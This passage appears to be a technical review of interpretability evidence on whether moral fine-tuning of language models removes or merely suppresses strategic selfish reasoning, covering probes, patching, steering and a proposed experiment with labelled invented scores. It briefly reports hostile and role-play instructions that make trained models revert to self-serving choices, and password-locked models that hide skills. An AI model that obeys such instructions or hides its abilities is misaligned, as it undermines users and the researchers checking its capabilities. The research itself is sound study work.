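The average shift of 12.18 logits multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by almost 200,000. Some very large shifts pull this average up, but the median shift of 6.83 logits still multiplies the odds by over 900. Of the 17 dilemmas where the tuned model did not shift towards "Yes", 15 had a sympathetic version told by the wrongdoer.

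The last row of the table gives the cosine between two directions in the residual stream. One is the average activation on sympathetic versions minus the average on condemning ones. The other is the output vector for "Yes" minus the one for "No". If the two are at right angles, moving along the first doesn't directly change the verdict. The cosine is 0.04 before tuning and 0.31 after. Random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the value before tuning isn't far from chance and the value after is well above it. The paper's headline figure, an alignment 8.4 times larger after tuning, is less informative than the two values because it divides by a number close to zero.

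Konrad and colleagues then used activation patching on the tuned model. They copied the layer 20 residual stream at the last token from one version of a dilemma into a run on the other version, excluding dilemmas whose two verdicts were less than 2 logits apart. Copying from the condemning version into the sympathetic one moved the verdict 88.5% of the way to the condemning verdict. The reverse patch moved it 52.1% of the way to the sympathetic verdict. They attribute the difference to the tuned model's default lean towards "No", which the first patch pushes with and the second pushes against.

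A patch like this copies everything the model has gathered at that token, including a partly formed verdict. In a narrower intervention, the researchers found four directions that capture most of the difference in framing and took out the part that points towards the verdict. Removing the remaining part from the model's activations shrank the shift by 82% at layer 20, while removing four random directions shrank it by at most 23%. The tuned model therefore represents the framing separately from the verdict in the middle of the network, and the framing influences the verdict later.

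They also looked for the attention heads through which the framing affects the answer. Replacing the output of the ten strongest heads with its average over all the dilemmas cut the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04 logits. Doing the same to ten random heads barely changed the shift. However, they chose and tested the heads on the same 100 dilemmas. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) found in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that this practice makes components look more specific than they are.

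### Did the pretrained model ignore the framing?

*Decoded but Unused* concludes that instruction tuning changed how the model reads out the framing, not whether the model represents it. The results fit this conclusion, but they could also arise if the pretrained model was not answering the question. Training a model only to continue text does little to make it treat "Yes" and "No" as verdicts on a story.

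Pretrained models use moral content when the prompt is a sentence to complete. Liga and colleagues gave 14 models, half of them pretrained only, phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and compared the probabilities of words like "justified" and "wrong". In every model, they found attention heads that shifted these probabilities when the heads' output was replaced with their output on a slightly different phrase. Konrad and colleagues could rerun their stories with a similar unfinished sentence at the end. If the pretrained model's verdict then followed the framing, instruction tuning would have taught it to answer questions rather than to use moral information.

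The probe can also pick up differences in narrator and vocabulary, since the sympathetic and condemning versions differ in these as well as in moral outlook. In *Shingeki no Features*, a related project on Gemma 3 4B with 40 of these dilemmas, probe accuracy peaked at 80% after controls for writing style. Steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference in verdicts. That direction may therefore be a good marker of framing without being the main way framing affects the answer.

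It is also unclear which part of the tuning mattered. The two Gemma checkpoints differ by everything their developer did after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and most of that had nothing to do with morality. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that, across 13 open models, a shared set of directions for moral approval is already present after pretraining, and that supervised fine-tuning changes it more than later preference training does. Konrad and colleagues repeated their behavioural test on other models from three families and always found that framing shifted the verdict. Those models were all instruction-tuned, so only Gemma-3-4B can be compared before and after tuning.

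Instruction tuning seems to have connected information already in the network to the model's answer. Moral fine-tuning that suppressed selfish calculation would have to do the opposite, disconnecting information about the best selfish move from the answer. Researchers could then use a probe to identify that move equally well before and after moral training, but altering the information inside the network would change the answer only before training.

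Such a disconnection might not be limited to morality. Liga and colleagues found that the heads behind moral verdicts play the same role in judgments of manners, taste, evidence and prudence (the agent's own interests). When the prompt contained the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs of phrases as for the other kinds. When it didn't, their share for moral pairs was about 10% lower. Training that altered these heads to change a model's moral choices could therefore also change how it judges its own interests.

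### Branch points between ethical theories

If a model follows different internal paths for different ethical theories, training could change its choices by favouring one path and leaving the others intact. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026, ACL) looked for layers where such paths separate. They call a layer a branch point if at least one of its attention heads carries information relevant to both utilitarianism and deontology, and the relevant units in the next part of the layer largely differ between the two theories.

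The researchers measure the overlap between two moral theories by dividing the number of units both use by the number that either uses. If 40 units go with utilitarianism and 50 with deontology, including 10 that go with both, the overlap is 10/80, or 0.125. Where the overlap is below a set limit, the researchers block the signal from the shared heads to the units that only the unwanted theory uses, and leave the rest of the layer running as before. In three chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, this made the answers favour the wanted theory more often, even though the prompt didn't mention it.

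Much of this evidence depends on the names of the theories. The researchers selected units by how strongly they promote the word "deontology" or "utilitarianism", then scored the models on which of these words they produced. Blocking a unit that promotes a word makes the model produce that word less often, whether or not its reasoning changes. They report that human raters also supported the method, which makes a change in reasoning more plausible.

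*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) also finds a separation, using a different approach. In three instruction-tuned models, one direction tracks whether a text reasons from rules or from consequences, and a second direction, at right angles to the first, tracks whether the verdict is favourable. A model could therefore change its style of moral argument without changing its verdict, or the reverse. Neither paper compares a model before and after moral training, so they only suggest where such training might act.

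### Moral rewards against random rewards

Arth Singh's *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* compares a model before and after moral training. The main experiments trained Gemma-2-27B, an instruction-tuned model with 27 billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some runs added the rewards for moral actions or moral reasoning described earlier to the game points, with a weight of 0.5. In others, the whole reward was a random number between 0 and 4, whatever the model did.

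The noise-reward control trains the model with the same procedure but gives it random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are better. It therefore shows how the training procedure alone changes the network.

Singh tested the models on 205 short stories with four possible actions each. Every action has a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful, deceptive, manipulative, selfish and unfair it is, and lower is better. In some tests, the prompt contained an instruction designed to make the model disregard morality. Both moral runs in the table below, and one of the two random-reward runs, included similar instructions in a quarter of their training episodes.

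The table shows averages over five repetitions.

| Training | Score on ordinary prompts | Average rise under hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| **Random reward** | 0.058 | 0.177 |
| **Random reward, with hostile instructions** | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| **Reward for moral actions, with hostile instructions** | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| **Reward for moral reasoning, with hostile instructions** | 0.045 | 0.030 |

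Training with hostile instructions had almost no effect unless the reward also had moral content. Training only on game points also had little effect in a smaller test with 30 stories. The average rise was 0.153 for the model trained this way, 0.162 for the untrained model, and about 0.03 for each of the two moral models.

Some role-play instructions still brought back self-serving choices. Under the main instruction, the model rewarded for moral reasoning scored 0.167, compared with 0.045 on ordinary prompts and 0.280 for the untrained model. The disposition to choose selfishly therefore partly survived training. Picking the selfish option from a list of four takes little strategic skill, so the scores don't measure how well the model can plan.

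The training also had little selfish play to suppress, because the model already cooperated in over 95% of rounds beforehand, compared with about 98% afterwards. Singh did not test whether the model could predict an opponent, find the best reply or plan for a last round, either before or after training. The experiment shows how moral rewards change a cooperative model's choices in stories, but it is only weak evidence of what they would do to a skilled selfish player.

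Because the model cooperated so often, the reward for moral actions was positive for only 10 of 3,040 answers. Singh suggests that rare rewards can still push training in a moral direction, but acknowledges that a rare reward with no moral content might have had the same effect. The two moral runs also ended up very similar internally, as the next comparison shows, although one got a graded score for every answer and the other got almost no moral feedback. Some unnoticed difference between these runs and the random-reward runs could have caused part of the effect.

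### How similar are the activations?

Singh used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare whole layers between models. Researchers run both models on the same prompts and subtract each model's average activation from its activation for each prompt. For each model, they then make a table of the similarity between every pair of prompts, measured by the dot product of their activations. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It is 1 if both models arrange the prompts the same way and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common.

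Suppose a layer held a single number per prompt. If one model gives three prompts the values −1, 0 and 1, and another gives them −10, 0 and 10, the CKA is 1 because only the scale differs. If the second model instead gives them 1, −2 and 1, it groups the first and third prompts together and sets the second apart, and the CKA is 0.

| Compared with the untrained model | Average CKA over 46 layers | Lowest CKA |
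|---|---|---|
| **Reward for moral reasoning** | 0.824 | 0.086, at layer 0 |
| **Reward for moral actions** | 0.830 | 0.090, at layer 0 |
| **Random reward** | 0.981 | 0.872, at layer 2 |

The moral rewards changed the arrangement far more than the random reward did. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, since the random-reward run lasted 127 episodes and the moral runs only 95. But random rewards push the parameters in different directions from one update to the next, while any consistent reward keeps pushing them in the same direction, so a consistent reward for writing short answers might lower CKA as much as a moral one. The CKA results don't include the model trained only on game points, which would have been a useful comparison.

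Singh takes the very low CKA values at layer 0 as a sign that moral training changes how the model first encodes prompts with hostile instructions, but they may instead result from how CKA is calculated. In the steering experiment, Singh read the activations at the last token of each prompt. If the CKA comparison did the same, and every prompt ends with the same formatting token, that token starts with identical numbers each time. The first layer can add only a little information from earlier tokens. CKA then subtracts what the prompts have in common and ignores the scale of what remains, as it did with the values −10, 0 and 10. A tiny change in the first layer could therefore lower the CKA sharply while leaving the activations almost the same.

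The high CKA of the random-reward model doesn't rule this out, because its first layer may have changed even less. Researchers could check by measuring the size of the change at layer 0 relative to the whole activation, and by repeating the comparison at tokens in the middle of the prompt. The overall contrast would remain even without layer 0, since the average for the model rewarded for moral reasoning would be about 0.84, still well below 0.98.

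Even a low CKA would not show that an ability is gone. CKA compares how a layer arranges a particular set of prompts before and after training. The prompts here are moral stories, most of them with hostile instructions. Training could completely change how the model arranges these stories and still leave it able to compare payoffs as well as before.

### One direction reproduces most of the gain

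Singh next tried to reproduce the effect of moral training by steering the untrained model. To do this, Singh subtracted the untrained model's average activation at layer 21 from that of the model rewarded for moral reasoning, using prompts with hostile instructions. Adding the difference to the untrained model's activations cut the average rise in its score from 0.173 to 0.054. Full training cut it to 0.030, so steering achieved 83% of the reduction from training.

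Steering at the same strength left the score on ordinary prompts almost unchanged. Doubling the strength worsened that score, and quadrupling it made most answers unusable. At half the original strength, steering at layers 18 and 24 had little or no benefit. These checks make general disruption an unlikely explanation. However, Singh used the same 205 stories to extract and test the direction and to choose the strength, so the 83% may be somewhat too high.

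The paper reports that steering recovers about 94% of training's gain under the other hostile instructions but only 29% under role-play. The 29% is the drop in the raw score, from 0.280 to 0.198, not a share of training's gain. According to the paper's own tables, steering recovers about 83% of that gain under role-play and 84% under the other instructions. Steering therefore reproduces the trained model's weakness under role-play as well as its strengths.

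Singh attributes that weakness to competing attention heads. Switching off 160 heads one at a time in the trained model made its choices under role-play worse in 25 cases and better in 38. The cut-off for counting a change was only 0.02 on 30 stories, whose scores vary much more than that, so many of these heads may have been classified by chance.

The large effect of a single direction suggests that moral training added a fairly simple push, which is more likely to override strategic calculation than to erase it. The missing experiment is to subtract that direction from the trained model while it plays games with varied payoffs and partners. If the model then found the best selfish moves as well as it did before moral training, the push would have been suppressing that ability. If it only chose selfish options more often, the direction would control its inclination, and the result would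 reveal little about whether it could still reason strategically.

### A lower score on moral judgments

Moral training made Gemma-2-27B worse at one test of morality. On 200 yes-or-no questions about everyday right and wrong, the untrained model got 78% right, while both morally trained models got 66.5%. Training with random rewards left the score at 78%. Nearly all the answers were readable, so the drop came from changed judgments rather than formatting errors. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model showed no such drop on ordinary prompts.

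Adding an instruction to the prompt restored most of the lost accuracy. Over five repetitions of the training with hostile instructions, the model rewarded for moral reasoning averaged 67.9%, but 75.7% when the prompt included one of those instructions. The untrained model scored 78.0%, so the instruction recovered (75.7 − 67.9)/(78.0 − 67.9), or 0.77, of the loss. This share falls to 0.68 if the untrained model gets the same instruction, which raises its score to 79.3%. The instruction contained no answers to the questions, so the trained model must still have had much of the knowledge it needed. It may have become too quick to call things wrong, in which case an instruction that loosened its standards would help. Counting how often it wrongly condemned and how often it wrongly excused would test this.

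### Traces of narrow training

A difference between two checkpoints can also come from how narrow the training was. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single theme, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text, averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered ordinary questions. The model trained on baking then inserted recipes into its answers.

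The researchers then used a language model to investigate what each fine-tuned model had learned. It identified the general theme in 91% of cases when given these differences and up to five prompts, compared with 39% when given as many as 50 prompts but not the differences. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes these traces. When every training example shares a theme, the model can improve by keeping that theme constantly active. In all three models they tested, replacing the difference with the original model's activity made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training text, and in two it also improved predictions on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, although one model then learned the false facts less well.

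They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. None of their 33 models was trained with a moral reward, but the warning plausibly applies to Tennant and colleagues' model, which was trained on one game, and to Singh's. A direction that separates a morally trained model from its original might represent a constant theme, such as duty or fairness, that affects everything the model writes. Researchers could check for this by measuring the direction while the model processes web pages about gardening or football. If the direction is as strong there as in a game, it reflects a general effect of the training more than a decision about whether to betray a partner.

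## What can interpretability prove, and which experiment would decide?

Measurements inside a network can show that a morally trained model still works out the best selfish move, but they can rarely show that it has lost the ability to do so. Even showing that it still does takes several methods, because a probe may detect information the model never uses, an apparent preference in the middle layers may come from the method used to read them, and steering can create a selfish choice as well as release a suppressed one. To tell the four outcomes apart, researchers would have to combine these methods with tests of how the models play and how readily they relearn selfish play, using copies of one model trained with different rewards.

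### What a probe can work out by itself

Suppose a probe correctly predicts the best selfish move from a morally trained model's activations 95% of the time. The model may still work out that move, or the probe may work it out by comparing the payoffs, which are in the prompt and so are probably in the activations too. Even a linear probe can do this if the activations hold two payoffs as separate numbers, since it only has to subtract one from the other.

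Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only memorise which word has which tag.

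| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| **With one hidden layer** | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and its accuracy on meaningless ones. The probe with a hidden layer is slightly more accurate on real tags than the probe without one, but its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it does almost as well on meaningless tags.

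In a game, a probe could exploit other shortcuts, since the best reply may often be the action listed first or the one whose row contains the largest number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control that suits this problem. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the link between position and label but removes any other link between activations and labels. For games, researchers could shuffle the best replies among payoff tables that list the same action first and have their largest number in the same cell.

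A network with random parameters is another useful comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. Similarly, a simple probe on a language model with random parameters could distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

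None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe reads. In *Decoded but Unused*, a probe could read a story's framing from the pretrained model, but the framing hardly affected the model's verdicts.

### Reading the middle layers

When the logit lens shows a middle layer favouring "Defect" in a model that ends up cooperating, the result could come from bias in the lens rather than from a decision to defect that later layers reversed. The lens applies to every layer a matrix that training fitted to the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives some words systematically more probability than the last layer does, until the very end of the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds the lens's top predictions for early layers hard to trust at all.

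Swapping the labels helps separate word bias from strategy. Suppose the lens shows "Circle" ahead of "Square" by 1.5 logits in games where Circle is the best reply, and by 0.9 where Square is. Half the sum, 1.2, is a constant bias towards the word "Circle", and only half the difference, 0.3, depends on which reply is best. A researcher who tested only the first kind of game would attribute the whole 1.5 to strategy. Researchers should also swap the order of the labels, because the shape of the neutral-label curves in the override study depended on which label the prompt listed first.

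The tuned lens, which learns a small correction for each layer, reduces the bias towards particular words, but it is risky for this question. Researchers fit it to the model's final output, and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) points out that this makes it favour that output over intermediate values. A suppressed calculation is an intermediate value that disagrees with the output, so the tuned lens might hide it.

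### How an intervention can create a choice

If adding a direction makes a morally trained model defect, training may have suppressed a calculation that the direction released. Or the intervention may have caused the defection through a mechanism the model never otherwise uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen even when researchers patch only one direction. A network with two numbers is enough to illustrate the problem.

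Let g be 1 if defecting would earn the model more than cooperating and −1 if it wouldn't, and suppose that no later layer uses g. Let s be a switch that makes the model defect when it is 1 but stays at 0 in every normal game. In normal games, the model's state (g, s) is then (1, 0) when defecting would earn more and (−1, 0) when it wouldn't, and the model cooperates in both cases.

A researcher copies one direction, the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, from the game where betrayal pays into the other game. The two states differ by √2 along this diagonal, so the patch adds (1, 1) and the state becomes (0, 1). This turns the switch on, and the model defects. This model never acts on the gain from betrayal, but the researcher seems to have found where it represents that gain and acts on it.

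Copying the whole state shows the mistake, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves the switch off, and the model cooperates. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend whole-state patching as the reference for this reason in *Whose Effect Is It?* They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, patching the other diagonal would move the switch to −1, which exactly offsets the first patch.

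The problem is worst when researchers train the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching it best produces the desired answer, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this patch usually changes the output more than copying the whole state does. On a film-review task, patching a DAS direction moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the natural effect instead of rewarding it for a larger one.

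The risk that DAS relies on such unused routes seems to depend on the model and the method. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted routes in four models that were inactive on every normal prompt. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the easily detectable kinds of planted route supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neuron activations outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task when DAS had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Checking for out-of-range activations also misses many routes in which every neuron stays within its usual range.

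Steering directions are not unique either. Many changes to the residual stream have no effect on later layers, so adding one of them to a steering direction gives a different direction with the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, used different methods to extract two sentiment directions from Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine between them was −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet the texts they produced differed in sentiment by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. This experiment is weaker evidence than the mathematical argument, because two directions that barely affect the text would also give similar results.

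In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but they often had the opposite effect on individual examples. A study of games should therefore report the number of games in which the model moved towards the best reply, as well as the average shift.

Training a steering vector can also teach a model something new. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained one constant vector per layer and left the rest of the model frozen. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, accuracy averaged 74.6%, against 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% without training. They conclude that the models already had the expertise and the vectors only brought it out. But such vectors also learned arbitrary rules, including a table of word pairs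 that no model could have known. To distinguish existing expertise from newly learned rules, they test whether the vector still works on inputs that weren't in its training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), for example, trained vectors matched a fine-tuned model on familiar inputs but did much worse on inputs that lay between the training points.

### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find a selfish calculation in a morally trained model doesn't prove that the calculation is gone, because researchers may have looked in the wrong place. The logit lens can't detect a calculation in the attention patterns, or in directions that don't correspond to words. *The Dead Salmons* notes that switching off the right component may change nothing because another component takes over its function. There may also be no single right component. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small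 enough that every candidate explanation could be listed, and found that several circuits, and several algorithms, fitted the same network.

A failed search is more informative if the same search has succeeded on models known to have the skill. Suppose survival and removal seem equally likely beforehand, and the search never gives a false positive. If it finds 90% of surviving skills, a failure lowers the probability of survival from 50% to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If it finds only 30%, the probability falls only to 0.35/0.85, or 41%. Password-locked models would let researchers measure the search's detection rate, though a skill hidden by moral training may be harder to find than one hidden behind a password.

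### What strong evidence would look like

The best evidence that a strategic calculation survived would be an internal variable that

- follows the best selfish reply when the payoffs, the labels and their order change,
- still does so after moral training, and
- changes the choice when researchers reconnect it to the output.

Changing the payoffs and labels rules out the possibility that the model's answers are just habits tied to a word or a position. The reconnection, which matched checkpoints make possible, rules out the possibility that the information can be read from the model but that the model doesn't use it.

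Suppose Circle has the higher payoff in game X, but the morally trained copy of a model answers "Square" because Circle would be a betrayal. In game Y, Square has the higher payoff. Researchers run the original model on Y, but at one layer they replace the last token's whole residual stream with the moral copy's from X. If the original model's answer changes to "Circle", the moral copy's state must have carried something that favoured Circle, even though the copy itself would have answered "Square".

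*Decoded but Unused* has a formula for the size of such an effect in a single model, and it works here as well:

share moved = (patched − unpatched) / (target − unpatched).

The score is the logit for "Circle" minus the logit for "Square". If the original model scores 5 on X, −3 on Y without the patch and 2 on Y with it, the share moved is (2 + 3)/(5 + 3), or about 0.63.

This patching test could still mislead, because the patched state may contain only the raw payoffs of X, which the original model's later layers then compare. The right control is to patch from a copy that never had the skill. Its state also contains the payoffs, so if patching from it works just as well, the original model is doing the calculation. The two copies' layers must also still be compatible after separate training, which we can test by patching from a copy trained on random rewards.

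### An experiment to tell the outcomes apart

The following design is this reference's own proposal. None of the studies described so far combines its tests.

The experiment needs an open model that can find best replies when the actions have neutral names, and many can't. In the 48 neutral games of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, Qwen2.5-72B did best, but it came close to equilibrium in only 54% of them, even when it always gave its most probable answer. Researchers should therefore screen candidate models first, on perhaps 400 games in which each label and each position is the best reply equally often. With 400 games, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2 points.

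Researchers then teach the chosen model a made-up game with its own scoring rules, so that they can include a control model that lacks this skill. They make the following copies, each at least five times with different random seeds.

| Copy | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral** | Total points, minus a penalty for betraying a cooperator | The model in question |
| **Selfish** | Total points alone | Effect of game training without a moral rule |
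| **Random reward** | Random numbers as reward | Effect of the procedure alone |
| **No-skill control** | Moral training, but no lessons in the made-up game | Baseline for relearning and patching |
| **Locked** | Good play only after a password | A known case of suppression, to check the tests |

Payoffs, labels and partners vary throughout training so that no single word is always the right answer. Mixing ordinary text into the training data dilutes the constant theme that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns about. The penalty should be larger than any gain from betrayal in training, but smaller than the gain in some test games.

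Every copy then takes six tests:

- **Stated beliefs.** The copy gives the probability of each move by the other player. The opponents are simple programs, so the right answer is known.
- **Best replies.** The prompt asks for the move that earns the most points, first by default and then with worked examples.
- **Competitive games.** In Matching Pennies against an opponent who picks heads 70% of the time, the matching player should always pick heads, and nobody is betrayed.
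- **Advice to a third party.** A user asks which move would earn a named player the most, without asking the model to play.
- **Relearning.** Researchers retrain each copy on solved games and test it on new ones after 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 examples.
- **Patching.** Researchers copy states between checkpoints as described above.

The relearning experiment should have a second version that freezes the network and trains only one constant vector per layer. These vectors are the same for every game, so the frozen network has to compute any difference between its answers to two new games. If the vectors restore best replies in the moral copy but not in the control, the ability to compare payoffs very probably survived moral fine-tuning.

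The next table gives the results that each outcome predicts for the moral copy.

| Test | Removed | Suppressed | Redirected | Absent from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated beliefs** | Worse than the random-reward copy's | Accurate, at least with help | Accurate, and its own moves depend on them | Poor in the original too |
| **Best replies** | Poor even with help | Moral by default, good with help | Good once the prompt restores the selfish goal | Poor in the original too |
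| **Competitive games** | Poor | Good, unless the suppression covers all games | Good | Poor in the original too |
| **Advice to a third party** | Poor | Good, unless the suppression covers talking about it | Good | Poor in the original too |
| **Relearning** | No faster than the control | Faster | Faster, if it needs any | No faster, for the original either |
| **Patching into the original** | No more effect than a patch from the control | Moves the answer to the best selfish reply | Carries beliefs and the best move for the new goal | No more effect than a patch from the control |

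Suppression and redirection are the hardest to separate because both predict good results in most rows. Games like the camping trip can distinguish them, because a redirected model should change its move when its prediction changes, while a model that only vetoes betrayal need not.

Researchers should fix the cut-offs for each verdict before they run the tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, also asks researchers to state the assumptions behind such a claim, test at least one and explain what would change if that assumption failed. For example, if patching from the random-reward copy disrupts the original model's play, researchers must drop the patching row and base the verdict on behaviour and relearning.

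### A mixed result

The outcome may well differ between parts of strategic reasoning. These invented scores, in per cent, are for the made-up game.

| Test | Original | Moral | Selfish | Random reward | No-skill control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the opponent's move** | 90 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 52 |
| **Best reply by default** | 92 | 31 | 93 | 91 | 50 |
| **Best reply as advice** | 91 | 87 | 92 | 90 | 51 |
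| **Best four-round plan as advice** | 80 | 34 | 82 | 79 | 30 |
| **Same, after 50 solved games** | 84 | 41 | 85 | 83 | 40 |

The moral copy predicts its opponent as well as the original does. It plays the best selfish reply only 31% of the time, but names it 87% of the time when asked on someone else's behalf. The original scores 92%, so the prompt recovers (87 − 31)/(92 − 31), or 0.92, of the gap. The control gets only 51% with the same prompt. The moral copy can therefore still find the best reply, but doesn't use that ability by default.

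On planning, however, the moral copy finds few of the best four-round plans, and 50 solved games help it no more than they help the control. The selfish copy kept the skill, which suggests that the moral penalty caused the loss, rather than game training in general. Perhaps a model that never betrays a cooperator gets no practice at noticing that the last round is different. At this stage, the conclusion would be that moral fine-tuning removed the skill, as far as 50 examples can show.

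Suppose the researchers then patch the moral copy's state from a last round into the original model, and the original's answer shifts 45% of the way toward betrayal, compared with 4% for a patch from the control. This would mean the moral copy still represents that betrayal is the most profitable move in the last round, so fine-tuning would not have removed that part of planning. The moral copy might still be unable to put a whole plan together, which patching a single move can't test.

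The skill taught through the made-up game is also probably easier to remove than skills learned in pretraining, because it was added by fine-tuning. If it survives moral training, pretrained skills probably do too, but its loss would be only weak evidence that they are removed too.

### How to put the question

These results can't settle whether moral fine-tuning removes strategic reasoning, because the question is too broad. To make it testable, researchers have to specify which part of strategic reasoning they mean, what training the model had already received, how they try to elicit the reasoning, and what they compare the model with.

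One experiment could train two copies of Gemma2-2b-it, the model Tennant and colleagues used, for 1,000 episodes each, one with a 3-point penalty for betrayal and the other with random rewards. Both copies would then get 50 solved payoff tables and be tested on whether the first finds the best reply under new labels more often than the second. If they score the same, the next step would be to check whether the original model could find the best reply under new labels at all.
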